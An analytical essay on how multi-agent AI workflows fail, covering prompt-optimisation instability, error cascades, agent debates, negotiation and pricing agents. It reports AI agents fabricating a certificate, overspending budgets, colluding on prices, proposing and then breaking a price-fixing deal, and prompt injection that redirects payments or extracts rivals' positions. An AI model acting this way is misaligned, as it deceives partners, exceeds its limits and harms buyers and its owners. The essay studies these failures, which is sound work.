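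Optimisation can damage something that the score leaves out. In the workflow experiment, Shao and colleagues let AFlow improve a coding workflow for 20 rounds. The resulting workflow simply wrote three answers and picked one, but the share of requests for malicious code that it refused fell from 36 to 6 per cent. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and working malware is more detailed than a harmless imitation. A purchasing workflow optimised for price and speed could lose its supplier checks in the same way if its score doesn't reward them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

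### Seven rounds of rewriting a prompt

The most detailed record of a prompt getting worse comes from medicine. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) examines Pythia, a group of agents that rewrites a prompt for finding symptoms in doctors' notes. The researchers used 200 notes for development and kept another 200 for validation. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B.

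Pythia started with only the name of a symptom. In each round, one agent classified the development notes, and the system calculated sensitivity, the share of real cases it found, and specificity, the share of other notes it correctly cleared. If either fell short of its target, a second agent explained the errors and a third rewrote the prompt to correct them. When a rewrite lowered the F1 score, Pythia returned to the previous prompt and used the failed one as an example of what to avoid. With TP for cases found, FP for false alarms and FN for cases missed, that score is

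F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Cagan and colleagues ran seven rounds for each of three symptoms. They also tried two remedies. A steering agent stepped in whenever the results failed to improve and told the system to try a different direction. A selector agent waited until all seven rounds had finished, then chose the version with the best F1 on the development notes. These are the F1 scores on the validation notes:

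| | Shortness of breath | Chest pain | Brain fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of notes with the symptom | 23% | 12% | 3% |
| First round | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Seventh round | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Best result with steering agent | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Version chosen by selector agent | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Best version in hindsight | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Experts' word list | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.058 |

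For brain fog, the rarest symptom, sensitivity swung between 1.0 and 0.0. The system tightened the prompt to avoid false alarms, missed real cases, loosened it to recover them, and then overcorrected again. This resembles the overcorrecting balancing loops described earlier, except that the correction here was a rewritten paragraph with no fixed strength.

In the third and sixth rounds, the prompt missed every case of brain fog, yet its accuracy was between 95 and 97 per cent. Only six of the 200 validation notes described brain fog, so a system that always answers "no" is right 97 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, the prompt had missed all six cases and raised four false alarms.

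Cagan and colleagues argue that the instability grew worse as symptoms became rarer. The extreme swings in sensitivity fit that claim, but the drop in F1 doesn't. F1 fell by 45 per cent for shortness of breath but by only 17 per cent for chest pain, which was about half as common.

The case against steering is also weaker than the paper suggests. For brain fog, the steering agent reached its highest development score, 0.47, with a prompt that found none of the six validation cases. This is overfitting, where a system learns the peculiarities of its practice examples. The steering agent did somewhat worse than the selector for chest pain and tied with it for shortness of breath. In the group's own account, CLAI concludes that people shouldn't try to steer a chaotic process. CLAI also claims that steering intensified the swings, but the paper reports that steering reduced them on the development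 notes.

The selector prevented the collapse, but it chose the first-round version for every symptom, so the company would get the same results by stopping after one round. For brain fog, the second-round version would have scored 0.44, but the development notes contained too few cases for the selector to identify it. Selection may be safer simply because a system that keeps every version can return to one from before the damage. Cagan and colleagues suggest a different reason, that the process that produced the prompts didn't use the selection criterion. However, Pythia had used the same development F1 to decide when to undo a rewrite, so the two weren't independent.

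### From rare symptoms to rare sales

No one seems to have repeated this experiment with leads, so the following is an inference. If 3 per cent of a lead-qualifying agent's leads buy, it faces a similar imbalance and could be right 97 per cent of the time by rejecting every lead. A sales manager would notice if the agent did that, but might not notice if it stopped recognising one kind of customer.

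Small numbers also make it hard to choose between prompts. A sample of 200 leads would include about six buyers. A prompt that recognises half of all buyers would find at least five of the six about 11 per cent of the time, and at most one just as often. If an agent tried seven such prompts and their errors were independent, there would be about a 56 per cent chance that at least one found five or six buyers. The agent would adopt that prompt because it looked excellent, although it recognises only half of all buyers. The agent would need about 100 buyers, or 3,300 leads, to measure the share of buyers a prompt recognises with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

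This problem could be better or worse in sales than it was with hospital notes. A company can collect more leads and wait to see which ones end in a purchase. But clinicians had labelled every note, while an agent that rejects leads gets feedback only on the ones it accepts.

### When repeated optimisation helps

Many of these loops do improve results. Pan and colleagues cite work in which repeated self-refinement significantly improved generated code. CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* reports success with an earlier workflow that used similar agents to find signs of cognitive problems. Pooled training also helped in the Beer Game, although separate training made the supply chain perform worse. The monthly retraining of lead scores at the Chinese carmaker at least did no visible harm.

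Yuksel, Castro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) make the closest claim for business workflows in *A Multi-AI Agent System for Autonomous Optimization of Agentic AI Solutions*. In their system, agents propose changes to other agents, test them and evaluate the output. They report significant improvements in quality, relevance and actionability across several industries. But the system evaluates its own output, and the essay experiment shows why readers outside the loop should confirm such gains.

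Code is different because a program either passes its tests or fails them, however the model rates it. Costs in the Beer Game and conversions in the carmaker's trial provided similar outside checks. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) also argues, from theory, for evidence of quality that is independent of the score. Wahi's reason is that retraining a model, choosing among its outputs and rewriting its prompt can all exploit a mistake in the score, and which method is most vulnerable depends on where the mistake lies.

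An outside check can still be too narrow. AFlow's coding tests were objective, but they didn't measure whether the system refused harmful requests. A high accuracy score can also hide unstable answers. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* found that a more accurate prompt could still give different answers after small changes in wording. Adding stability to the score made the answers vary less.

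Testing an agent's changes on new examples helps show whether it has learned something general or only memorised the training examples. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent added specialist advice to a prompt for mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 60 to 66.7 per cent on the training problems but fell slightly, from 51.1 to 50.2 per cent, on separate validation problems. The agent recorded that such additions didn't carry over and spent the rest of the run simplifying the prompt. If it had looked only at the training score, it would have kept adding advice.

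That agent also chose one final prompt by considering its whole history of attempts, instead of taking the version with the best validation score. Its choice scored 52 per cent on 150 test examples, against 49.3 per cent for the best-validated version. The difference is four correct answers, which is too small to show that an agent's judgement beats the selector's simpler rule.

A company can also control how often the agent changes itself. If an agent receives 200 leads a day and 3 per cent of them buy, it needs about 17 days of leads to get 100 buyers, plus the time those buyers take to decide. An agent that rewrites its prompt every night will make most of its changes before it has enough sales to tell whether the last one worked.

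## How do errors and endless loops spread between agents in one workflow?

An agent can spread a mistake without learning it, just by passing it to another agent that accepts it. If the second agent builds on the mistake and hands its result to a third, an error cascade has begun.

Even a one-way chain is less reliable than its parts. If ten steps each succeed 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, the chance that all ten succeed is

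0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599

or about 60 per cent. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, use the same formula to show that 100 steps with 99 per cent reliability all succeed only 37 per cent of the time.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. If all ten steps failed on the same 5 per cent of cases, 95 per cent of runs would succeed. If no two steps ever failed in the same run, only 50 per cent would. The formula also counts a run as failed once any step fails, although a later agent may notice the mistake and fix it. It also leaves out feedback, which can cause one mistake to lead to many more.

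### When one mistake causes others

Suppose each wrong message causes R further wrong messages on average. One original mistake causes R more in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. For R below 1, the expected total, including the original, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 5 when R = 0.8, 10 when R = 0.9 and 20 when R = 0.95. When R is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. R is the loop gain for the number of mistakes, so its threshold is 1, the same as for the loops in prices and stocks.

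Cascades vary widely around the average of five mistakes. If the number of further mistakes that each mistake directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for random counts, about 45 per cent of mistakes cause no others when R is 0.8, while a few lead to dozens. A workflow above the threshold can also appear stable in a test, because a cascade that starts with a single mistake still dies out 69 per cent of the time when R is 1.2. The other 31 per cent of cascades keep growing until something stops them.

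### How an invention becomes a record

Suppose a supplier-search agent finds a packaging firm with no food-safety certificate on file and makes up a plausible certificate number and expiry date. The compliance agent checks that the field has an entry and that the date hasn't passed, then approves the firm. The ordering agent sees the approval, buys 5,000 boxes, and writes "approved supplier, certificate valid" in the agents' shared memory.

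A month later, the search agent looks for packaging again. It finds a certificate, an approval and a completed order, which look like separate pieces of evidence but all depend on the same fabrication. Suppose the agent starts with even odds that the certificate is real, and each record is nine times as likely to exist if the certificate is real than if it is not. Three independent records would justify 99.9 per cent confidence (729/730), but three copies of one record justify only 90 per cent.

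The workflow may never correct this mistake. A real firm can deliver good boxes on time even though the agent invented its certificate, and each delivery raises the firm's rating. If the agent had invented the whole company, the missing delivery would have exposed the error.

Leaving the field empty would have been safer, because it would have given the compliance agent a reason to ask for the certificate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DCFA* that later agents can often find missing information, but fabricated content is hard to verify and persists.

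The paper is about finding the earliest step whose correction would have prevented a failure. It cites a benchmark in which leading methods identified that step about 15 per cent of the time in records of 10 steps, hardly better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. In records of nearly 100 steps, their accuracy was close to zero. A company that discovers the invented certificate a year later therefore can't count on another language model to find where it came from.

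*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a test where groups of agents estimated probabilities. In one pipeline, the later stages settled on a confident estimate without checking that the earlier stages had found substantial evidence. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

### How readily agents adopt a false claim

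*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how false claims spread through groups of agents. An agent counted as having adopted a claim if its output implied the claim or depended on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it.

In their model, an agent that reads another agent's false claim adopts it with probability β in each round, and an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if

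βρ > δ

Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly its connections help a claim spread. If every agent reads every other agent's messages, ρ equals the number of other agents. The ratio βρ/δ works like R, because an agent convinces about βρ others per round and holds the claim for 1/δ rounds on average.

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to four arrangements:

| Arrangement | β | δ | Average final adoption |
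|---|---|---|---|
| Central hub | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with messages between neighbours | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

Agents hardly ever dropped a claim once they adopted it. Even at the highest value of δ, they kept it for 40 rounds on average. With the decentralised values, three agents that all read one another would have an R of 0.37 × 2/0.025, or about 30. Each has only two others to convince, so in practice the claim would quickly reach all three and stay. R would fall below 1 only if each agent had a more than 74 per cent chance of dropping the claim in each round.

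The threshold is useful only for loops. In a one-way chain ρ is 0, so the formula predicts no lasting growth, but a claim can still reach every later agent. The fitted values may also be too pessimistic for business, since they describe agents collaborating in general-purpose software. A purchasing agent that can look up certificates in an official register might drop false ones much more often.

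### Failed corrections

Patel and colleagues summarise a broader taxonomy of failures by Cemri and others (2025), who collected more than 1,600 annotated records from seven agent frameworks. Cemri's group identified 14 kinds of failure, including repeating steps and failing to recognise when to stop, and sorted them into faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking. They argue that better models won't remove all of these failures, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly structured organisation.

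*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a later taxonomy of what happens after the first mistake. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks, including medical, financial and coding questions, in which groups of agents debated an answer. They classified the errors in 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. About 95 per cent included a failure to recover from an error, and 83 per cent included a faulty consensus. The first figure is high partly because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct itself.

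The comparison with 500 successful debates says more. About 91 per cent of those also contained at least one error.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreement too early | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong framing that persisted | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, so the groups differed mainly in whether the agents recovered from them. The chain formula therefore overestimates the risk of failure when agents can repair one another's mistakes.

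When the initial majority was wrong, debate among the agents corrected it only about a third of the time. Agents that started in a minority with the right answer lost the argument more than twice as often as they changed the group's answer. Many failures appeared in the second round, just after the agents first saw one another's responses.

Increasing a team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 75 to 36 per cent on two sets of questions that require several facts. In the packaging example, access to the certificate register would probably help more than adding four agents.

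All of these figures come from benchmark questions, and most of the debating models were small or medium-sized. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that their debates don't represent long-running systems in which agents interact through files, tools and memory. Unlike a debate, which ends with its answer, a purchasing workflow may save a wrong answer and base the next order on it. But invoices, deliveries and complaints can expose a mistake that all the agents accepted.

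### What "17 times" measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations across six benchmarks. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with one another. In centralised teams, they reported to an orchestrator. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator, but the agents also sent some messages directly to one another.

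| Structure | Tasks completed | Average turns | Failure rate relative to one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column gives trace-level amplification, an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the amount of text in the agents' records. It does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because a single agent already failed 53 per cent of the tasks. The fourth column shows the effect on results as a ratio calculated from the completion rates. Kim and colleagues put that ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than their average completion rates imply.

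*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if n agents make independent errors, and one surviving error spoils the result, the team's failure probability is at most n times a single agent's. The teams in Kim and colleagues' main comparison had at most four agents, so their limit would be 4, well below 17.2. This confirms that the two measures differ, yet *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the 17.2 beside its theorem as though they were the same.

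The theorem shows how an orchestrator could help. If four agents each make an error 5 per cent of the time, at least one error gets through in 18.5 per cent of runs. An orchestrator that catches half the errors reduces this to 9.6 per cent.

Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams omitted relevant context in 8.3 per cent of cases, against 24.1 per cent for independent agents. But hybrid teams had the highest rate of coordination failures (12.4 per cent), such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what. A company that adds direct messages between agents to a centralised workflow may therefore create new errors.

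The amplification factor didn't significantly predict success by itself once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams. This is only weak evidence that cascades don't matter. Kim and colleagues used a single value of the factor for each of the five structures, so the analysis could hardly separate error amplification from other differences between the structures.

The type of task mattered much more. Centralised teams did 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which they could divide into separate investigations. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, all the teams did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. On WorkBench, which consists of common business activities and is the closest of the six to procurement, the teams' results ranged from 11 per cent worse to 6 per cent better.

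In procurement, several agents can investigate different suppliers at once, but the order has to wait for the chosen quote. The size of the losses may differ in practice, because Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets, so messages between agents left less capacity for reasoning. A company could pay for more computing but might gain little, since the most robust result was that extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Many newer models will exceed that on routine work.

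### Exchanges that never end

Two agents can get stuck without either making a mistake. Suppose the ordering agent won't create an order without an approval number, and the compliance agent won't issue a number without an order to inspect. Each asks the other for the missing item, as its instructions require. Each message prompts one reply, so the exchange continues until something outside the loop stops it.

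Some exchanges seem endless but eventually stop. For example, two agents could keep thanking each other for every update. If each message has a 95 per cent chance of drawing a reply, the average exchange lasts 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 messages, and about one in 20 exceeds 58. The messages do not harm the order, but they use computing time and fill the agents' context.

Agents can also repeat a loop in different words each time. Suppose a cost agent rejects supplier A as too expensive and proposes supplier B. A quality agent then rejects B as unreliable and proposes A again, with a new explanation. A program that looks for identical messages would miss the loop. Pitre and colleagues call this switching between answers oscillation. Adding a hierarchy reduced oscillation but not the overall failure rate, perhaps because a supervisor can end an argument by choosing the wrong answer.

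Benchmarks reveal little about endless exchanges because a test usually stops at a final answer or a fixed number of rounds. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested agents in more realistic conditions. They ran continuously and had email accounts, persistent storage and access to the chat service Discord, and their owners and other people could contact them at any time. In this setting, a new message can restart a conversation that seemed to be over. The paper's case studies were designed to find individual examples of failure, so they can't show how often a company should expect one.

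The number of messages alone doesn't distinguish a stuck workflow from a busy one. Kim and colleagues fitted the average number of turns T for a team of n agents with

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six. A limit of 50 turns might catch a stuck team of three but interrupt a team of six during normal work. It is better to check whether the state of the order has changed. If 20 messages have produced no new quote, document or approval, the agents are probably stuck.

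### When a checking agent helps

An agent that checks messages before others use them can stop a cascade. If it catches a fraction d of the wrong messages, R, the average number of further wrong messages each one causes, falls to R(1 − d). With R = 1.5, catching half lowers R to 0.75, and the average cascade ends after four wrong messages, including the first.

This works only if the checker has an independent chance of catching each wrong message. Suppose instead it always catches wrong prices but never catches invented certificates, and the two are equally common. It still catches half of all mistakes on average, and wrong prices stop immediately. But R remains 1.5 for invented certificates, so those errors can keep multiplying.

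A checker's accuracy is a poor guide to its value, because two equally accurate checkers can catch very different numbers of errors. Suppose one agent reads 1,000 certificates and misreads 50, and a second agent that is also 95 per cent accurate reads them again. If their errors are independent, the second agent will repeat only two or three of the 50 mistakes. If both struggle with the same badly scanned documents and have 40 mistakes in common, the second agent will catch only ten.

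Majority voting also depends on the agents making errors independently. Patel and colleagues calculate that if five agents each make an error 5 per cent of the time, a majority vote reduces the error rate to about 0.1 per cent. But if all five agents make the same mistake in 2 per cent of cases, the vote can't reduce the error rate below 2 per cent.

Patel and colleagues defend their assumption of independence partly by citing different random seeds and sampling settings. But many answers from one model can share the same mistake, as Long and colleagues' votes in the Beer Game suggest. Patel and colleagues also recommend using different models, which is a better argument. They work for Lyzr, the company behind the design, and their claimed 14,700-fold improvement in reliability matches the ratio between an error rate of 5 per cent and their target of 3.4 errors per million. Confirming the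 lower rate directly would require checking about a million outputs to find three or four errors.

Pitre and colleagues found that teams built from a single model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but recovered from mistakes less often. They suggest that agents using the same model share blind spots, although their experiment didn't measure which mistakes the agents had in common. They also found that agents became more confident during a debate even when they were wrong, so a checking agent's stated confidence can't replace evidence that an answer is correct.

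Using different models doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In Kim and colleagues' small test of mixed-model teams on web research, centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while decentralised teams scored 2 points higher. A weaker model may make different mistakes from the agent it checks but still make too many.

The information a checker has access to may matter more than which model it uses. In the packaging example, five different models that read only the supplier record would probably all have approved the invented certificate, while a second copy of the search agent's model could have caught it by looking up the certificate number in the issuer's register.

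## What happens when buying agents deal with selling agents?

In the packaging example, one company owned every agent, so a manager could read all the messages and switch the workflow off. If the search agent had been dealing with a supplier's agent, the manager would have had only the buyer's log, which would show each quote but not why the supplier's agent raised it.

The two firms also have no shared objective. Every extra dollar the buyer pays goes to the seller, so they may not even agree on which price changes are errors. Either firm can stop its own agent, but it then loses the deal, and the other firm's agent continues with other customers. In the Amazon book case, the spiral continued for at least ten days, although either seller could have ended it alone.

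### The first offer usually wins

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which shopping agents act for customers and sales agents act for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. The shopping agent searches, questions businesses, receives offers and pays for one. Its result is

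utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price, so a suitable $20 meal might be worth $40 to the customer and leave them $20 better off. If the customer required outdoor seating and the restaurant had none, the same meal would leave them $20 worse off.

When the agents received only the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the best possible result. In the ordinary search, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

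The agents also favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and the third hardly ever. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in the mildest case (GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor) the rates were 60 and 13.3 per cent, a 4.5-fold advantage.

This bias toward the first offer doesn't necessarily harm buyers. In a related test of search rankings, the three businesses were identical. If the offers here were also equally good, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. The losses with longer lists are better evidence of harm. Bansal and colleagues hypothesize that more searching brings in more poor early offers, which the agents then accept.

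None of the agents in this market learned from earlier sales. If sellers did learn, the bias could create a reinforcing loop. Suppose one packaging supplier spends an hour checking its stock before quoting, while a rival quotes at once. If buying agents take the first acceptable quote, the careful supplier loses orders until it drops the check. Quotes then become faster and less reliable. Bansal and colleagues warn of a race for speed but didn't simulate one. A buyer could avoid rewarding speed by opening all quotes together at a deadline.

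Later work has begun to study sellers that adapt. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit the biases of shopping agents.

### Overspending and stalled bargaining

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents bargain over the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each of nine models bought from and sold to every model, including itself. The seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer had one of five budgets, from 120 per cent of the retail price down to 80 per cent of the wholesale cost. That makes 20,250 negotiations. The prompts told both agents to refuse any deal that broke their limit, but some accepted one anyway:

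| Model | Exceeded its budget as buyer | Sold below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

These models are all more than a year old, and the test deliberately included budgets too low for any acceptable deal. Still, the better negotiators weren't always better at staying within budget. The researchers rated o3 the strongest bargainer overall, but it overspent about seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini.

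A generous budget could also work against the buyer. Some buying agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, and the seller then moved its price towards that figure. A few buyers paid more than the retail price, even though they knew what it was. Average discounts were almost nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. Part of that gap may arise because a buyer with very little money can only accept a large discount.

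Zhu and colleagues call a negotiation deadlocked if it reaches 30 rounds without a deal or a refusal. Most deadlocks involved weaker buyer agents with small budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, which kept sending requests for a lower price after the seller had given its final one. When the budget is below the seller's cost, no price is acceptable to both sides, so the buyer should leave. Without the 30-round cap, the negotiation would have continued until one of the agents ended it.

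Using a weaker agent than the other side was expensive, particularly for sellers. In 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, weaker models selling to DeepSeek-R1 received 7 to 14 per cent less than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to itself. Weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more. These figures are for the price paid, although the paper describes the sellers' loss as lost profit. The percentage loss of profit would be larger. If a product costs $80 and normally sells for $100, a 14 per cent lower price removes 70 per cent of the profit.

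Aggression doesn't seem to make agents better negotiators. PYMNTS reports that in an MIT contest with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, warm agents consistently did better than ruthless ones. When one designer told an agent to care only about winning, other agents routinely walked away from it. However, one successful agent used prompt injection (hiding instructions in a message) to make its opponents reveal their private positions.

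### High prices without an agreement

Zhu and colleagues' agents bargained over each product separately. But when sellers meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before, which can keep prices high. Economists call it collusion when firms hold prices above the competitive level by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can learn to collude by trial and error. In their simulation, two sellers each had a cost of 1 per unit. The competitive price, at which neither could earn more that period by changing its own price, was about 1.47. A monopolist owning both would have charged about 1.92.

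Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices. It kept a table with an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run profit from charging price a after seeing prices s. The table had 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375, entries. After each period, the program updated one of them:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + δ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned and s′ is the new pair of prices. The maximum is the highest estimate in the table for s′. The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on the table.

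Sellers can sustain high prices when they take future profits into account. Per 100 potential customers, two sellers that both charge 1.92 earn about 33.8 each per period. If one cuts its price to 1.66, it earns about 41 in that period. But if the rival responds and both charge 1.47 in the next period, each earns only 22.3. Over the two periods, the seller that cut its price earns about 63, compared with 67.5 if both had kept charging 1.92.

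The programs earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made compared with competing sellers. They punished price cuts for a limited time, then gradually returned to the old prices. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, so that future profit mattered much less, the gain fell to 16 per cent. Programs with no memory also gained little. Both results suggest that the threat of punishment kept prices up.

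The programs learned very slowly, though. With mid-range settings, they took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than 2,300 years at one price a day. But prices began to rise much earlier.

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 periods. Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to maximise long-run profit, the recent prices, the agent's own results and its notes from the previous period. The prompt didn't mention cooperation or that the rival was a program, and the agents couldn't exchange messages.

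Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, and average prices ended above the competitive level with both. When the prompt included a reminder that a lower price usually leads to more sales, the agents charged 1.69 on average. When it instead repeated that profit was the goal, they charged more, sometimes above 1.92. A manager could easily write either sentence without thinking about competitors.

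In February 2026, agents using a newer model, GPT-5.2, did the same. With the second prompt, they charged 1.79 on average, about 22 per cent above the competitive price, and gained about 43 per cent of the extra profit a monopolist would make.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers restarted the GPT-4 runs from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, so concern about price wars may explain only part of the high prices.

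Buyers can benefit from the same kind of restraint. Fish and colleagues also had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, with the winner paying its own bid. When the researchers stressed in the prompt that lower bids mean higher profits, each agent's average profit was 11.5 per cent of the item's value, about what it would earn if both bid 77 per cent of the value and each won half the time. When they stressed instead that higher bids win more often, the average profit was 0.6 per cent. In an advertising auction, lower bids would reduce the revenue of the company selling the space.

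### Would it happen in a real market?

Critics of the earlier work argued that companies wouldn't use programs that take so long to train and that rivals can exploit. The GPT-4 results largely resolve the objection about training time. Fish and colleagues also report that several airlines and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have adopted generative AI for pricing.

A harder objection is that high prices may be a mistake. Calvano and colleagues say that high prices alone don't prove collusion, since a program might have failed to find a better price. Fish and colleagues define collusion more broadly, without requiring proof of punishment. Some of their agents charged more than a monopolist would, which helps neither seller and looks like an error. But GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three tests where it had no competitor. In the two-seller market, it tended to respond to a rival's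 price cut by lowering its own price, then gradually raising it over several periods. These results make it unlikely that mistakes explain the whole effect.

The simulated markets were also very simple, though high prices persisted when Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand, made one product better than the other, or gave the two agents different prompts. Calvano and colleagues found less collusion with three or four sellers, but still a substantial amount. But neither study included buyers that bargain or look for a new supplier, as a procurement department would.

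The test with different prompts is also somewhat encouraging. The agent with the lower-price prompt earned more than its rival, so a company that compared prompts by profit would have a reason to choose that one. If every company did the same, prices would fall, though probably not all the way to the competitive level.

Field evidence is worrying but inconclusive. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Adams and others (2026), which found that the gap between price and cost grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. However, better demand prediction alone could have the same effect.

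### A price agreement undone by one cent

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs a simulation in which competing sellers can talk to one another. In the basic version, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, managing stock, prices and suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. An Arena mode puts several agents' machines at the same location, Futurism reported.

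In a test from July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. The prices come from Reece (2026), a blogger quoting TechCrunch.

The cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64, so it needed to sell only 1.6 per cent more bottles to come out ahead. An agreement like that can't last unless the others punish whoever breaks it. Sol still didn't win the contest. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

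The broken agreement shows that a model may propose price-fixing when it can contact its rivals, but one case can't show how often agents would keep such an agreement. Emails like these would at least leave evidence for a manager or regulator. Fish and colleagues' agents raised prices without exchanging messages, so the evidence would have to come from the prices and the agents' notes.

Companies can't easily solve this by sharing their records with competitors. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's warning that regulators could treat even public information about a pricing algorithm as communication between rivals.

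### Stable prices can still be too high

A collusive price is high but stable. Suppose two colluding sellers normally charge 1.79, one drops to 1.50, and the gap then halves every period. The lower price rises to about 1.65, 1.72 and then 1.75. The loop gain is 0.5, the same as in a competitive market where the price returns to 1.47 just as quickly. The disturbance dies out in both markets, but customers in the first keep paying too much.

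An alarm for sudden price changes would therefore have caught the Amazon book but would miss this. It might even go off when a seller starts to compete. The sellers have little reason to investigate because they are earning more. To detect the problem, a buyer would have to compare the price with the supplier's likely costs or with a quote from a firm outside the group.

### When outreach agents write to inbox agents

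Automatic email created loops between organisations long before language models. If one simple out-of-office program replies to another, each reply can trigger the next, which is called a mail loop. The number of messages can also grow with each round. Suppose a shared address forwards every message to three people who are away, and their programs all reply to the shared address. One message produces three replies, those produce nine, and the fifth round has 243.

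RFC 3834, an internet standards document from 2004, sets out rules to prevent this. An automatic reply should carry a label in its hidden header, and other programs should not answer messages with that label. An out-of-office program should also not send the same person the same reply twice within several days.

These rules don't suit agents well. A company whose outreach agent writes in a salesperson's name has a commercial reason to leave out the label, because recipients may ignore automated mail. An agent may also reword every reply, so that it never sends the same one twice. Limiting agents to one reply a week would stop useful conversations too, since a 30-round negotiation would take more than six months.

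An inbox agent, which reads and answers mail for its owner, also receives messages written to influence it. Bansal and colleagues tested this kind of manipulation using business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every attempt, but hidden instructions often redirected all of the payments made by GPT-4o and two smaller models. Emails could contain the same instructions, which would put the owner at greater risk if the inbox agent can approve purchases than if it only sorts messages.

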